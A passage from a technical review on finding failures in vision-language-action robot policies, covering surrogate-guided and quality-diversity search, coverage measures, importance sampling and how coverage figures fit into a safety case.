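The largest gain over random testing was 29.7 percentage points, for GR00T-N1.6. Distance alone added at most 1.5 points, so nearly all the benefit came from the surrogate. OpenVLA failed so often that no search was necessary.

GR00T-N1.6 succeeded on 64.4% of random scenes but only 34.7% of scenes from the sorting version. Neither figure estimates success in use, because the sorting version selected difficult scenes on purpose and a household won't place seven objects at random across a desk. The difference does show that this policy's failures are predictable from the object and its pose. With the sorting version, a developer running 200 tests would see about 131 failures to learn from, compared with about 71 on random scenes.

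These experiments don't show that the method finds rare failures. The surrogate can't start learning until the tests include at least one failure and one success. If the policy failed in only 0.05% of scenes, 200 random tests would have about a 10% chance of including a failure, so most runs would probably end before the surrogate made any predictions.

A developer who has the training data can look for likely failures before any occur. *VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) starts with a pool of random scenes from VLATest. It favours scenes where the policy's planned action has little support among the nearest training examples in the policy's embedding space, then removes near-duplicates. In simulation, the policy failed 90.4% of the selected tests, which covered 82.7% of object positions, compared with 83.6% and 63.8% for VLATest's own tests. Because the method relies on the policy's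 encoder, it can overlook a clear cup that the policy encodes as an opaque one.

A surrogate can also predict the course of a run. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned world model to predict the next state, the controller's next action and whether the run will fail. With the best search algorithm, it found 22% to 79% more novel failures than the strongest alternative on simulated parking, humanoid and driving tasks. The controllers were trained with reinforcement learning and were not VLA policies.

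### Quality-diversity search

An optimiser that pursues only the highest failure rate tends to return many versions of the same failure. Quality-diversity search keeps a grid of different kinds of scene and looks for the worst scene in each cell. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, apply it to VLA policies under the name Q-DEG. They vary 25 numbers that set object positions, camera pose, light position and colours. Each round works as follows:

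1. An optimiser proposes eight scenes.
2. A repair step moves objects if the instruction no longer fits, for example if the bowl "next to the plate" is far from it.
3. The policy attempts the task four times in each scene, which gives a failure rate f.
4. The policy's internal activations at the start of the run determine the scene's cell in a 100 × 100 grid.
5. The optimiser receives a reward of f − t, minus a penalty for any repair, where t is the cell's threshold. If f exceeds t, the threshold then rises by a tenth of the difference.

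Thresholds start at zero, so a scene that fails three times out of four scores 0.75 in a new cell. The next such scene in that cell scores 0.675, and the eleventh scores only 0.26. By then, a scene in an unexplored cell can score higher even if it fails less often.

In simulated LIBERO tasks, Q-DEG found more varied scenes than random changes or an optimiser that searched only for failures. It also found more failures on π0.5, the most robust of the three policies. However, its grid of 10,000 cells is much too fine to measure coverage, because a budget of 3,200 rollouts tests 800 scenes, which can occupy at most 8% of the cells. The grid's two axes also capture only about half of the variation in the activations.

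Q-DEG sets f to zero if all four attempts fail, because its purpose is to collect successful runs for retraining. Zhao and colleagues ran 3,200 rollouts of the policy π0-FAST on scenes sampled uniformly from the full range, and the policy failed so consistently that no scene counted. In a safety test, the rule would discard some of the worst scenes, since a policy that fails 95% of the time in a scene has an 81% chance of failing four times in a row. A tester should keep such scenes and check separately, perhaps with a human operator, whether the task is possible in them.

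She should also rerun every scene the search reports. If the policy's true failure rate were 25% in all 800 scenes, it would fail exactly three of four runs in about 38 of them by chance.

In the same study, success rates depended strongly on the search that chose the scenes. The original π0.5 succeeded in 98.4% of runs on the standard tasks, 77.4% on difficult scenes found by random changes, 55.0% on those from the failure-only optimiser and 38.0% on those from Q-DEG. π0-FAST, however, did better on Q-DEG's scenes (54.8%) than on those found by random changes (29.2%).

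### Learned searchers and gradients

Reinforcement learning can train a second network to search for failures. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) rewards this network for reaching failures and penalises it for repeating a choice. If the tester supplies a list of possible changes, such as a black table or dimmer light, the network applies them one after another until the robot fails. The network can also search an embedding of images and text, where the nearest recorded rollout determines the result of each step. Each step then needs no new rollout, but any failure the network reports is a prediction until someone runs the scene.

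Given pairs of simulated rollouts, one successful and one failed, the network ranked the failure as riskier in 81% of cases on average. The best general-purpose vision-language model did so in 54%, barely better than guessing. The network's accuracy on changes absent from its training ranged from 61% to 80%, depending on the task. Most of the policies were older and smaller than current VLA models.

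Gradient search changes each scene parameter in the direction that brings the run closer to failure. A pass-or-fail result doesn't show that direction, so the tester needs a graded score. If the arm must stay at least 2 cm from a glass, the score can be its closest approach minus 2 cm. Runs that come within 9 cm and 3 cm of the glass both pass, but their scores of 7 and 1 show which was closer to failing. Most simulators can't calculate the gradient of this score with respect to the scene parameters, and contacts make the score jump. Estimating the gradient by changing one of 25 parameters at a time takes 26 rollouts per step, even without repeats. This is one reason to use optimisers that need only the scores.

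The same methods can also search over the wording of instructions. Q-DIG, a related method that Zhao and colleagues mention, searches for accurate instructions that still make a VLA policy fail.

### Evidence from real robots

Most of these searches ran only in simulation, and most of the real-robot trials tested repaired policies rather than the search. The main exception, *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), used an image generator to edit photographs from a real robot, for example by adding a person or changing the background. It then predicted the success rate as the share of edited images whose embeddings in the policy were still similar to those of normal images.

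The predictions were then compared with more than 500 real trials under twelve conditions, and were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Errors of this size are acceptable for choosing what to test next but too large for a safety claim. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference. The method had correctly predicted that the table's height would matter more. Both policies were diffusion policies, which generate motions by gradually removing noise, rather than VLA policies.

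| Study | Search result in simulation | Result on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| *FATE-VLA* | up to 29.7 points more failures than random testing | none |
| Liao and colleagues | 90.4% of tests failed, against 83.6% | success rose by 57.5% after repair |
| Zhao and colleagues | more varied failures than two simpler searches | arm reached the right bowl more consistently after retraining |
| Sagar and colleagues | 81% of pairs ranked correctly | correct risk order for four objects |
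| Majumdar and colleagues | none | predicted success off by 10 and 19 points |

A simulated failure is best treated as a candidate for testing on a real robot, since the policy may not fail there in the same scene. *SC3-Eval* (2026) points out that two evaluators can agree on a policy's success rate yet disagree on which runs fail and why. If a policy fails in 20 of 100 scenes in simulation and in 20 of the same 100 on a real robot, the two sets of failures could overlap completely or not at all.

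### Measuring the diversity of failures

Testers learn little more from a hundred failures with one cause than from a few, so they also need to measure how varied the failures are. *FATE-VLA* reports the share of desk positions where at least one test failed and the share of objects involved in at least one failure. For GR00T-N1.6, the sorting version, which produced the headline fall in success, raised the share of positions from 78.2% under random testing to 83.0% but lowered the share of objects from 95.7% to 84.8%. The weighted version raised the share of objects to 97.1%.

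Even the gain in positions is hard to interpret, because the sorting version had nearly twice as many failures, and more failures tend to cover more of the desk. A fairer comparison would use the same number of failures from each method.

Positions and objects describe the scene but not how the robot failed. *SPECOLA* (2026) scores each requirement of a task separately. In a bowl-stacking task, the benchmark gave all six of π0.5's failures the same score. In one, the robot had stacked the bowls but had not returned its arms to their starting position. In another, the arms had returned but the bowls had tipped over. The other four runs missed both requirements. The separate scores distinguish these three kinds of failure, which a pass-or-fail label would record as one.

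### Using coverage to direct the search

A search can only find failures in the domain the tester gives it. *FATE-VLA* searches over the object, its position and its orientation. On the kitchen grid, a search over those three factors could reach only 432 of 11,197,440 cells and 28% of the value pairs, however long it ran. A coverage report would show that every test used the same light, camera offset and container.

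Coverage also shows which areas the search has stopped testing. If the first three tests in one zone of the bench succeed, the surrogate may predict success throughout the zone and never select it again. A tester who sees only three tests there, compared with 150 in another zone, knows that the zone could still contain a narrow strip where the policy fails. She can reserve part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for the cells with the fewest tests.

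A covering array is a good starting point because the search then tries every pair of values before it concentrates on a few. Tuncali and colleagues used one with a simulated car and 200 tests per trial. The first 47 tests covered all 2,562 pairs of values for 16 factors. An optimiser then used the other 153 tests to adjust positions and speeds, starting from the most promising of the 47. It searched for cases on the boundary between a near miss and a slow collision. Over 20 trials, this combination came closer to that boundary on average than 200 random tests, or than the same array followed by random adjustments.

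### What an empty search proves

If a search finds no failures, the policy may be good or the search may be poor. The tester needs to know the search's power, which is the probability that it would have found a failure region of a given size. If the policy always fails in a region covering 0.05% of the input space, 1,000 uniform random tests have a power of 39%. If it fails in only half of its attempts there, the power drops to 22%.

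Suppose the tester initially thinks there is an even chance that such a region exists, and that the policy always fails there. After a search that finds no failures, the chance is still 38% if the search had 39% power, but 9% if it had 90% power.

No simple formula gives the power of an adaptive search, but she can measure it with planted failures:

1. Choose a region at random, such as a small patch of the bench under a narrow range of light.
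2. Add a rule that makes the robot open its gripper halfway through any rollout that starts in this region.
3. Run the search with its usual budget, without giving it or the person operating it the location.
4. Repeat with new regions and count how many the search finds.

If the search finds 18 of 20 planted regions, the tester can be 95% confident that its power is at least 72%, but only for regions like those planted. A real weak spot may be easier to find than a planted region with sharp edges, because success may fall gradually around it and a surrogate can pick up that trend. A real failure may also depend on a factor that the search never varies, and the power is then zero. The tester should therefore plant regions of different sizes and shapes, including some where the robot fails only part of the time.

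### Getting back to a failure rate

Importance sampling can correct for a search's bias towards failures by weighting each test. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x in real use and q(x) the probability with which the tester sampled it. The estimated failure rate over N tests is

(1/N) · Σ fᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if test i failed and 0 otherwise. The average is correct because sampling a scene ten times too often is cancelled by giving it a tenth of the weight.

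For example, the hospital robot works under emergency lighting in one of every 2,000 tasks. If a tester runs 500 rollouts under emergency lighting, where 200 fail, and 500 under ordinary lighting, where five fail, the raw failure rate is 20.5%. Each emergency rollout has a weight of 0.0005/0.5 = 0.001, and each ordinary one has a weight of 0.9995/0.5 = 1.999. The weighted estimate is (200 × 0.001 + 5 × 1.999)/1,000, or about 1.0%.

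The method can greatly reduce the number of tests needed when failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives a failure rate of 0.036% for one robot, at which ordinary sampling needs about 280,000 rollouts to produce 100 failures. Ideally, testers would sample each scene in proportion to its probability in use multiplied by the policy's chance of failing in it, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) explains for language models. Nobody knows the chances of failure beforehand, but a search can provide a rough estimate.

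The correction works only under certain conditions:

- The tester must know p, at least approximately. If emergency lighting is really twice as common as she thinks, its contribution to the failure rate doubles.
- She must also know q. A search that always runs the highest-scoring candidate has no easily calculated q, so she should use its results to design a fixed sampling distribution and then draw fresh tests from it.
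- q must be above zero wherever the policy can fail in use.
- The weights must not vary too much, or a few tests will dominate the estimate. They multiply if she also randomises events during a rollout. Twenty events with a weight of 2 each give a combined weight of about a million.

Mixing ordinary sampling into the search's distribution satisfies the third condition and limits the weights. If half the tests come from p, no weight can exceed 2. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture, guided by a surrogate, to derive a high-confidence bound on the failure probability.

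Even a mixture can't make up for a poor search. Suppose the policy always fails in two regions, each with 0.05% of real use, and the search has found only one. The tester draws 500 tests from that region and 500 from ordinary use. The true failure rate is 0.1%, but there is a 78% chance that none of her tests lands in the other region. She will then estimate a rate of about 0.05%, with an apparent margin of error of only 0.003 percentage points. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) also warns that missed kinds of failure can bias the estimate. The tester should report the search's measured power next to the failure rate, because the margin of error doesn't account for regions the search missed.

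## Judging whether a coverage figure is evidence

Even a test suite with 100% coverage may be too weak to find a policy's failures. A coverage figure is evidence that the tests would have exposed those failures only if suites with higher coverage reveal more failures than lower-coverage suites of the same size. The sizes have to match because adding rollouts tends to raise both coverage and the number of failures found, even if the two are otherwise unrelated.

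### What equal-size comparisons found in software

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) compares code coverage with fault detection for five large Java programs. Inozemtseva and Holmes used a tool to plant thousands of small faults, for example by reversing a condition or deleting a call. They drew 31,000 random suites from the programs' own tests, 1,000 for each program and size, and measured how much code each suite executed and how many planted faults it detected.

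Across software test suites of different sizes, the rank correlation between coverage and the share of faults detected was 0.79 to 0.95. Among suites of equal size, it was always lower. It fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for the program Apache POI, and from at least 0.80 to about zero for Joda Time. Stricter kinds of code coverage predicted fault detection no better than a count of executed statements.

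In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), Chen, Gopinath and colleagues object that nobody builds a suite by drawing a fixed number of tests at random. They also found a statistical problem in studies that record whether each suite detects one particular fault. If nearly every suite detects it, no property of the suites can correlate strongly with detection. In one of their examples, 23 of 6,068 tests reveal the fault. A random tenth of the tests detects it 91% of the time, so the correlation can't exceed 0.56.

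They instead built suites one test at a time, keeping only tests that executed new code, and compared them with random suites of the same size. Across 231 real faults, the suites chosen by coverage were more likely to detect the fault. Both findings can be true, because coverage can be a good way to choose the next test even if the final percentage is a poor guide to how many faults a suite would find.

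Chen and colleagues also removed tests from suites while keeping coverage the same, and the smaller suites were substantially less likely to detect the fault. Someone testing a robot policy therefore shouldn't delete repeated rollouts just because coverage stays at 100% without them.

### The case against neuron coverage

Results for neural networks are worse, though most concern neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests activate above a chosen threshold. This share depends heavily on the threshold. In a small example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), coverage drops from 67% to 17% when the threshold rises from 0 to 0.75.

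One study generated 2,095 test suites for eight image models. The researchers altered images to make the models fail, and adjusted the method to also increase neuron coverage. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and successful attacks, while 33 showed a negative correlation. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The researchers don't claim that neuron coverage is useless, but they warn against making it the goal of test generation.

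Earlier studies reported that suites with high neuron coverage found many faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes this mostly to the search for adversarial images, which are altered to fool a network, rather than to the coverage. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) adds that a few inputs are usually enough to reach high neuron coverage. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), one team retrained models on tests that raised coverage, but the models' quality did not improve accordingly. Yan and colleagues (2020), however, found that structural and non-structural coverage measures complement each other, and they identified situations in which the existing measures are useful.

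Input-space coverage avoids one of these problems. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high neuron coverage may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. If the training data contained no clear cups, the policy may have no units that respond specifically to them, so tests without clear cups could still activate every unit. A list of factors that includes "clear" would reveal the gap.

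Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question whether coverage should have to predict failures. A suite that contains only extreme cases may find many failures and still leave most ordinary conditions untested, so its coverage should be low. They instead require a coverage measure to have a known maximum, never to fall when a test is added, and not to depend on the order of the tests.

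NLC, a measure based on how much the units' activations vary, lacks all three. If two tests activate a unit at +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests at +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite tests more. NLC's designers proposed updating the figure only when it increases, but the result then depends on the order of the tests.

The share of cells reached has all three properties, as long as the list of cells stays fixed. The entropy of visited arm states doesn't have all three, because a rollout in which the arm gets stuck can lower it. The average distance from the demonstrations doesn't either. A tester can still report both numbers but shouldn't call them coverage.

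The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* reviewed 89 papers and found no consensus on how to evaluate coverage measures. Only five of the papers calculated the correlation between coverage and error detection. Most of the research is on image classifiers, and 50 papers used LeNet, a small early network. Transformers, the type of network behind most VLA policies, have received little attention.

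### An equal-size experiment for a VLA policy

*FATE-VLA* comes close to the needed comparison with its distance-only tests. At equal suite size, these tests found hardly more failures than random tests, although the failures may have been more varied.

Neelofar and Aleti report a more encouraging result for simulated self-driving cars. Coverage correlated strongly with bugs, whereas other measures of diversity showed zero, weak or inconsistent correlations. They define coverage as the area that test scenarios occupy on a two-dimensional map. But they used the test outcomes to build the map so that failures and successes lie apart, which may explain part of the correlation. Repeating the calculation with new tests on the same map would show how much.

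Training-data coverage has stronger support from the equal-size comparisons by Wang, Wu and colleagues. For test coverage, a developer could run the following experiment on the kitchen bench:

1. Take ten policies, built on different base models where possible.
2. Run each policy in 5,000 random simulated scenes and sort its failures into kinds before calculating any coverage.
3. From each policy's scenes, draw 1,000 random suites of 108 scenes.
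4. Build another 1,000 suites of 108 by repeatedly adding a scene that contributes many new value pairs.
5. Compare the average number of kinds of failure in the two sets of suites.

The 50,000 rollouts would take one simulator about 11 days at the average speed in VLATest. The developer could compare further coverage measures without new rollouts by building new suites from the same scenes.

The real sample size is ten, the number of policies, because all 2,000 suites for a policy reuse the same 5,000 scenes and so aren't independent. If the suites chosen by coverage contain more kinds of failure for nine of the ten policies, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 2% of the time. For eight of ten, the figure is 11%, which is too high for the result to be convincing.

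The size of the suites determines which failures can show a difference between choosing scenes by coverage and choosing them at random. A failure that occurs in 5% of scenes appears in 99.6% of random suites of 108, so choosing by coverage can hardly improve on that. A failure that occurs in 0.01% of scenes appears in about 1% of random suites and might be missing from the 5,000 scenes. Failures that occur in 0.2% to 2% of scenes are the most informative, because they appear in 19% to 89% of random suites.

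### Why reaching a cell does not reveal its faults

Voas's propagation-infection-execution model explains how a test can reach a fault without revealing it. To reveal a fault in ordinary software, a test has to run the faulty code (execution), the code has to put the program into a wrong state (infection), and that state has to change an output that someone checks (propagation). Stefani and colleagues apply the model to coverage cells and note that covering a cell meets only the execution condition.

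For a robot, even that may be too generous. Suppose the kitchen arm has trouble with mugs in the strip at the edge of one zone, a tenth of its area. In this strip, the policy aims at the wrong point half the time. In 60% of those cases the task fails, and in the rest the policy corrects itself or the fingers happen to catch the mug anyway. The chance that a rollout with the mug at a random point in the zone reveals the weakness is

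0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03

One rollout is enough to cover the cell, but the tester needs 99 for a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once.

She can improve all three factors. Narrower cells near the edge of the bench would force some tests into the strip, and repeating tests would give the policy more chances to aim wrongly. A stricter test oracle would help with propagation. If it flagged every badly aimed grasp, even when the task succeeded, 59 rollouts would be enough. A policy that recovers from its own errors is better for the user, but its recoveries hide weaknesses from a tester who checks only the final scene.

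### Separate coverage of images, language and state

A developer can report 100% coverage of images, 100% of instructions and 100% of starting states after testing almost none of their combinations. The kitchen grid shows how large the gap between separate and combined coverage can be. Its six factors that mainly affect the images (lighting, camera offset, position, orientation, distractors and table surface) form 8,640 cells. The object, the container and the form of the instruction make 432 cells for language, and the arm has three start postures.

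With 8,640 rollouts, the tester can reach every image cell once. She can vary the instruction and posture in the same rollouts, so coverage of each of the three inputs reaches 100%. But the three inputs together have 8,640 × 432 × 3 = 11,197,440 combinations of cells, and she has reached 0.08% of them.

Three separate reports, one for each kind of input, could cover every pair of values within each kind without measuring any pairs that link different kinds, such as a misspelt instruction and a folded arm. These cross-input pairs make up 855 of the grid's 1,374 value pairs, or 62%. Of the rest, 339 combine two image factors and 180 combine two language factors.

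Policies can fail when familiar values from different inputs appear in new combinations, as π0 did when Xing and colleagues swapped the viewpoints of two familiar objects. If testing pairs of values is enough, a single covering array over all ten factors can cover the cross-input pairs with about as many tests as an array for the objects and positions alone.

The array controls only the start of each rollout, so a slip halfway through may occur with a plain command under bright light but never with an unusual verb under dim light. To make the array cover slips too, the tester would have to trigger them deliberately and include them as an eleventh factor.

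### What each kind of measure can show

Each family of measures can give false assurance in its own way, and a different check exposes each one.

| Measure | What it can show | Typical false assurance | Check that exposes it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene parameters | which listed settings the tests combined | every listed setting is covered, but the policy fails at another bench height | repeat some cells in other kitchens and on other days | arranging and measuring each scene |
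| Semantic | which actions, objects and relations the instructions or labels contain | hundreds of phrasings are covered, but the policy ignores the instruction | change the instruction and keep the scene | labelling, and checking the labels of rare attributes |
| Embedding | which images or sentences in a reference set have no similar test | every cluster is covered, but the encoder merges clear and opaque cups | remove all tests with a known attribute and see whether coverage falls | collecting the reference set and inspecting the gaps |

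Scene parameters are the best basis for a claim that someone else has to check, because another tester can rebuild the scenes and recount the cells. Semantic counts are necessary for the instructions, where physical measurements don't help. An embedding is a poor basis for the headline figure, because the encoder determines which differences affect it.

### How much weight coverage deserves

Some engineers treat input-space coverage as necessary evidence, and EASA's objectives reflect this view. A random sample of ordinary tasks may never include emergency lighting, and success in daylight is not direct evidence that the policy will work under it. Anyone can check whether a condition is missing from a list of tests, which is much easier than checking whether a developer is right to be confident that the policy will generalise.

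This argument supports covering specific conditions, but it doesn't determine how many combinations to cover. The level at which a requirement stops, such as all pairs, needs its own justification. A missing cell also isn't a sign that the policy would fail there, since policies often succeed in conditions absent from both their training and their tests.

Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find under-tested parts of a program and advise against setting a target percentage. A target is easy to meet without improving the tests, for example by merging cells or running one easy rollout in each. A list of missing cells is still useful, because each one is a candidate for a new test. This view fits the experimental evidence best. Choosing tests by coverage beat choosing them at random in the study by Chen and colleagues, while the percentage alone was a poor predictor in the Java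 programs.

A third group would put statistical testing and runtime limits first. Customers and regulators care how often the robot fails in use, and testing on a random sample of real tasks measures that without dividing the inputs into cells. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that uniform coverage can misdirect effort, and they cite RELAI, a scheme by Cotroneo and colleagues that samples inputs according to how they occur in operation. Runtime limits don't depend on test inputs, so a cap on gripper force protects a person's hand even in a scene that nobody anticipated.

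Statistical testing for rare harms takes a very long time. To be 95% confident that a robot causes serious harm in fewer than one of 100,000 tasks, a tester needs about 300,000 tasks without such harm. At one minute per task, that takes 208 days of continuous running, and the tester has to start again after retraining the policy. Runtime limits work only for hazards that the robot can detect.

The choice between these approaches depends on whether the claim is about the overall failure rate or one specific condition. If the budget can't cover everything, runtime limits should come first for dangers that sensors can detect reliably, because such limits don't depend on a tester having thought of the right scene.

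### Coverage in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, explains how to build one for a machine-learning component. Developers start from the safety requirements of the whole system and work through six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it. Coverage matters most in the data and verification stages. In the data stage, developers have to show that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

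In a safety argument, a coverage figure supports only a narrow claim, such as "the tests contain every pair of the listed values". To connect that claim to safety, the developer must also argue that the list contains the factors that matter, that covering pairs is enough, that each test was repeated enough times, and that the oracle would have detected a failure. Raising coverage from 95% to 100% won't make up for a weakness in any of these claims.

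AMLAS also keeps the verification data from the model's developers. This matters for covering arrays because they are short. Developers who knew the 108 start settings could record demonstrations for those scenes, and the policy might then pass the array's tests without improving on other scenes.

UL 4600, a safety-case standard first published in 2020 and written mainly for driverless vehicles, sets no coverage threshold either. It requires developers to keep checking their claims after deployment with safety performance indicators, measurements chosen to show when a claim no longer holds. A robot developer could do the same by counting tasks outside the declared domain and failures of kinds that never appeared in testing.

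### A written claim for the kitchen bench

The table sets out a complete claim. The results are invented, but the design uses the bench's ten factors and a pairwise array.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Domain | One arm at a bench 90 cm high moves one of 12 listed objects into one of six listed containers, on a request in English. |
| Cells | Ten factors with 56 values form 1,374 value pairs. |
| Exclusions | The domain excludes wet objects, other bench heights, a dirty lens and people reaching across. The robot declines tasks if the object is in the leftmost 3 cm of the bench. No value pairs were removed. |
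| t-way level | 108 start settings contain every value pair, including pairs across images, language and posture. They reach 0.001% of full cells. |
| Repeats | The real robot ran each setting 25 times, with small random changes in position and light. Of 2,700 rollouts, 54 failed, and no setting failed more than three times. |
| Test oracle | Software checks the final scene and counts drops and collisions as failures. People reviewed 200 random successes and found no missed failures. |
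| Estimate of the unseen | In 1,000 random tasks from 50 homes, 20 failed, in nine kinds. Four kinds occurred once, so about 0.4% of future tasks should show a new kind of failure. |
| Search results | A search with 1,000 simulated tests found failures at the left edge of the bench, and the real robot reproduced them. After the robot began to decline those tasks, a second search found none. The search had found 18 of 20 planted regions. |
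| Policy version | The record identifies the weights, the chunk length of ten motions, the controller settings, the gripper and the cameras. |
| Expiry | The claim lapses after 12 months, after any change to the version, or if 1,000 monitored tasks include nine or more failures of new kinds. |

The array and the home sample both have a failure rate of 2%, but the match is a coincidence. Only the home sample estimates the failure rate in use. If the 1,000 home tasks were independent, the tester could be 95% confident that this rate is below 3%. But she ran 20 tasks in each home, so the tasks are not independent and the true margin is wider.

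The weakest part of this claim is the number of repeats. A setting that failed three times in 25 could have a true failure rate as high as 28%. Before relying on the claim, the developer should run more rollouts in those settings and look for a shared cause.

The expiry rule gives a reason to withdraw the claim. If the estimate of 0.4% is right, about four of the next 1,000 tasks should produce a new kind of failure, and the chance of nine or more is about 2%. Nine would suggest that the estimate was too low or that the robot's use has changed.

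### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who receives a coverage claim should ask:

- Who chose the cells, and did they do so before seeing the results?
- What would the figure be if every bin were half as wide?
- Which factors stayed constant during the tests, and at what values?
- Does the percentage count single values, value pairs, pairs of factors or full cells?
- Do the pairs link images, instructions and arm states, or did the developer cover each separately?
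- Can adding a test lower the figure, or can a different order of tests change it?
- What is the highest failure rate in a single cell that the repeats could have missed?
- How often does the oracle record a failure as a success?
- Would a policy that ignores the instruction have passed?
- Do suites chosen with this measure find more kinds of failure than random suites of the same size?
- Which rollouts came from random sampling, and which came from a search or a covering array?
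- Did the policy's developers know the test settings in advance?
- What has changed in the policy, the robot or its use since the tests?
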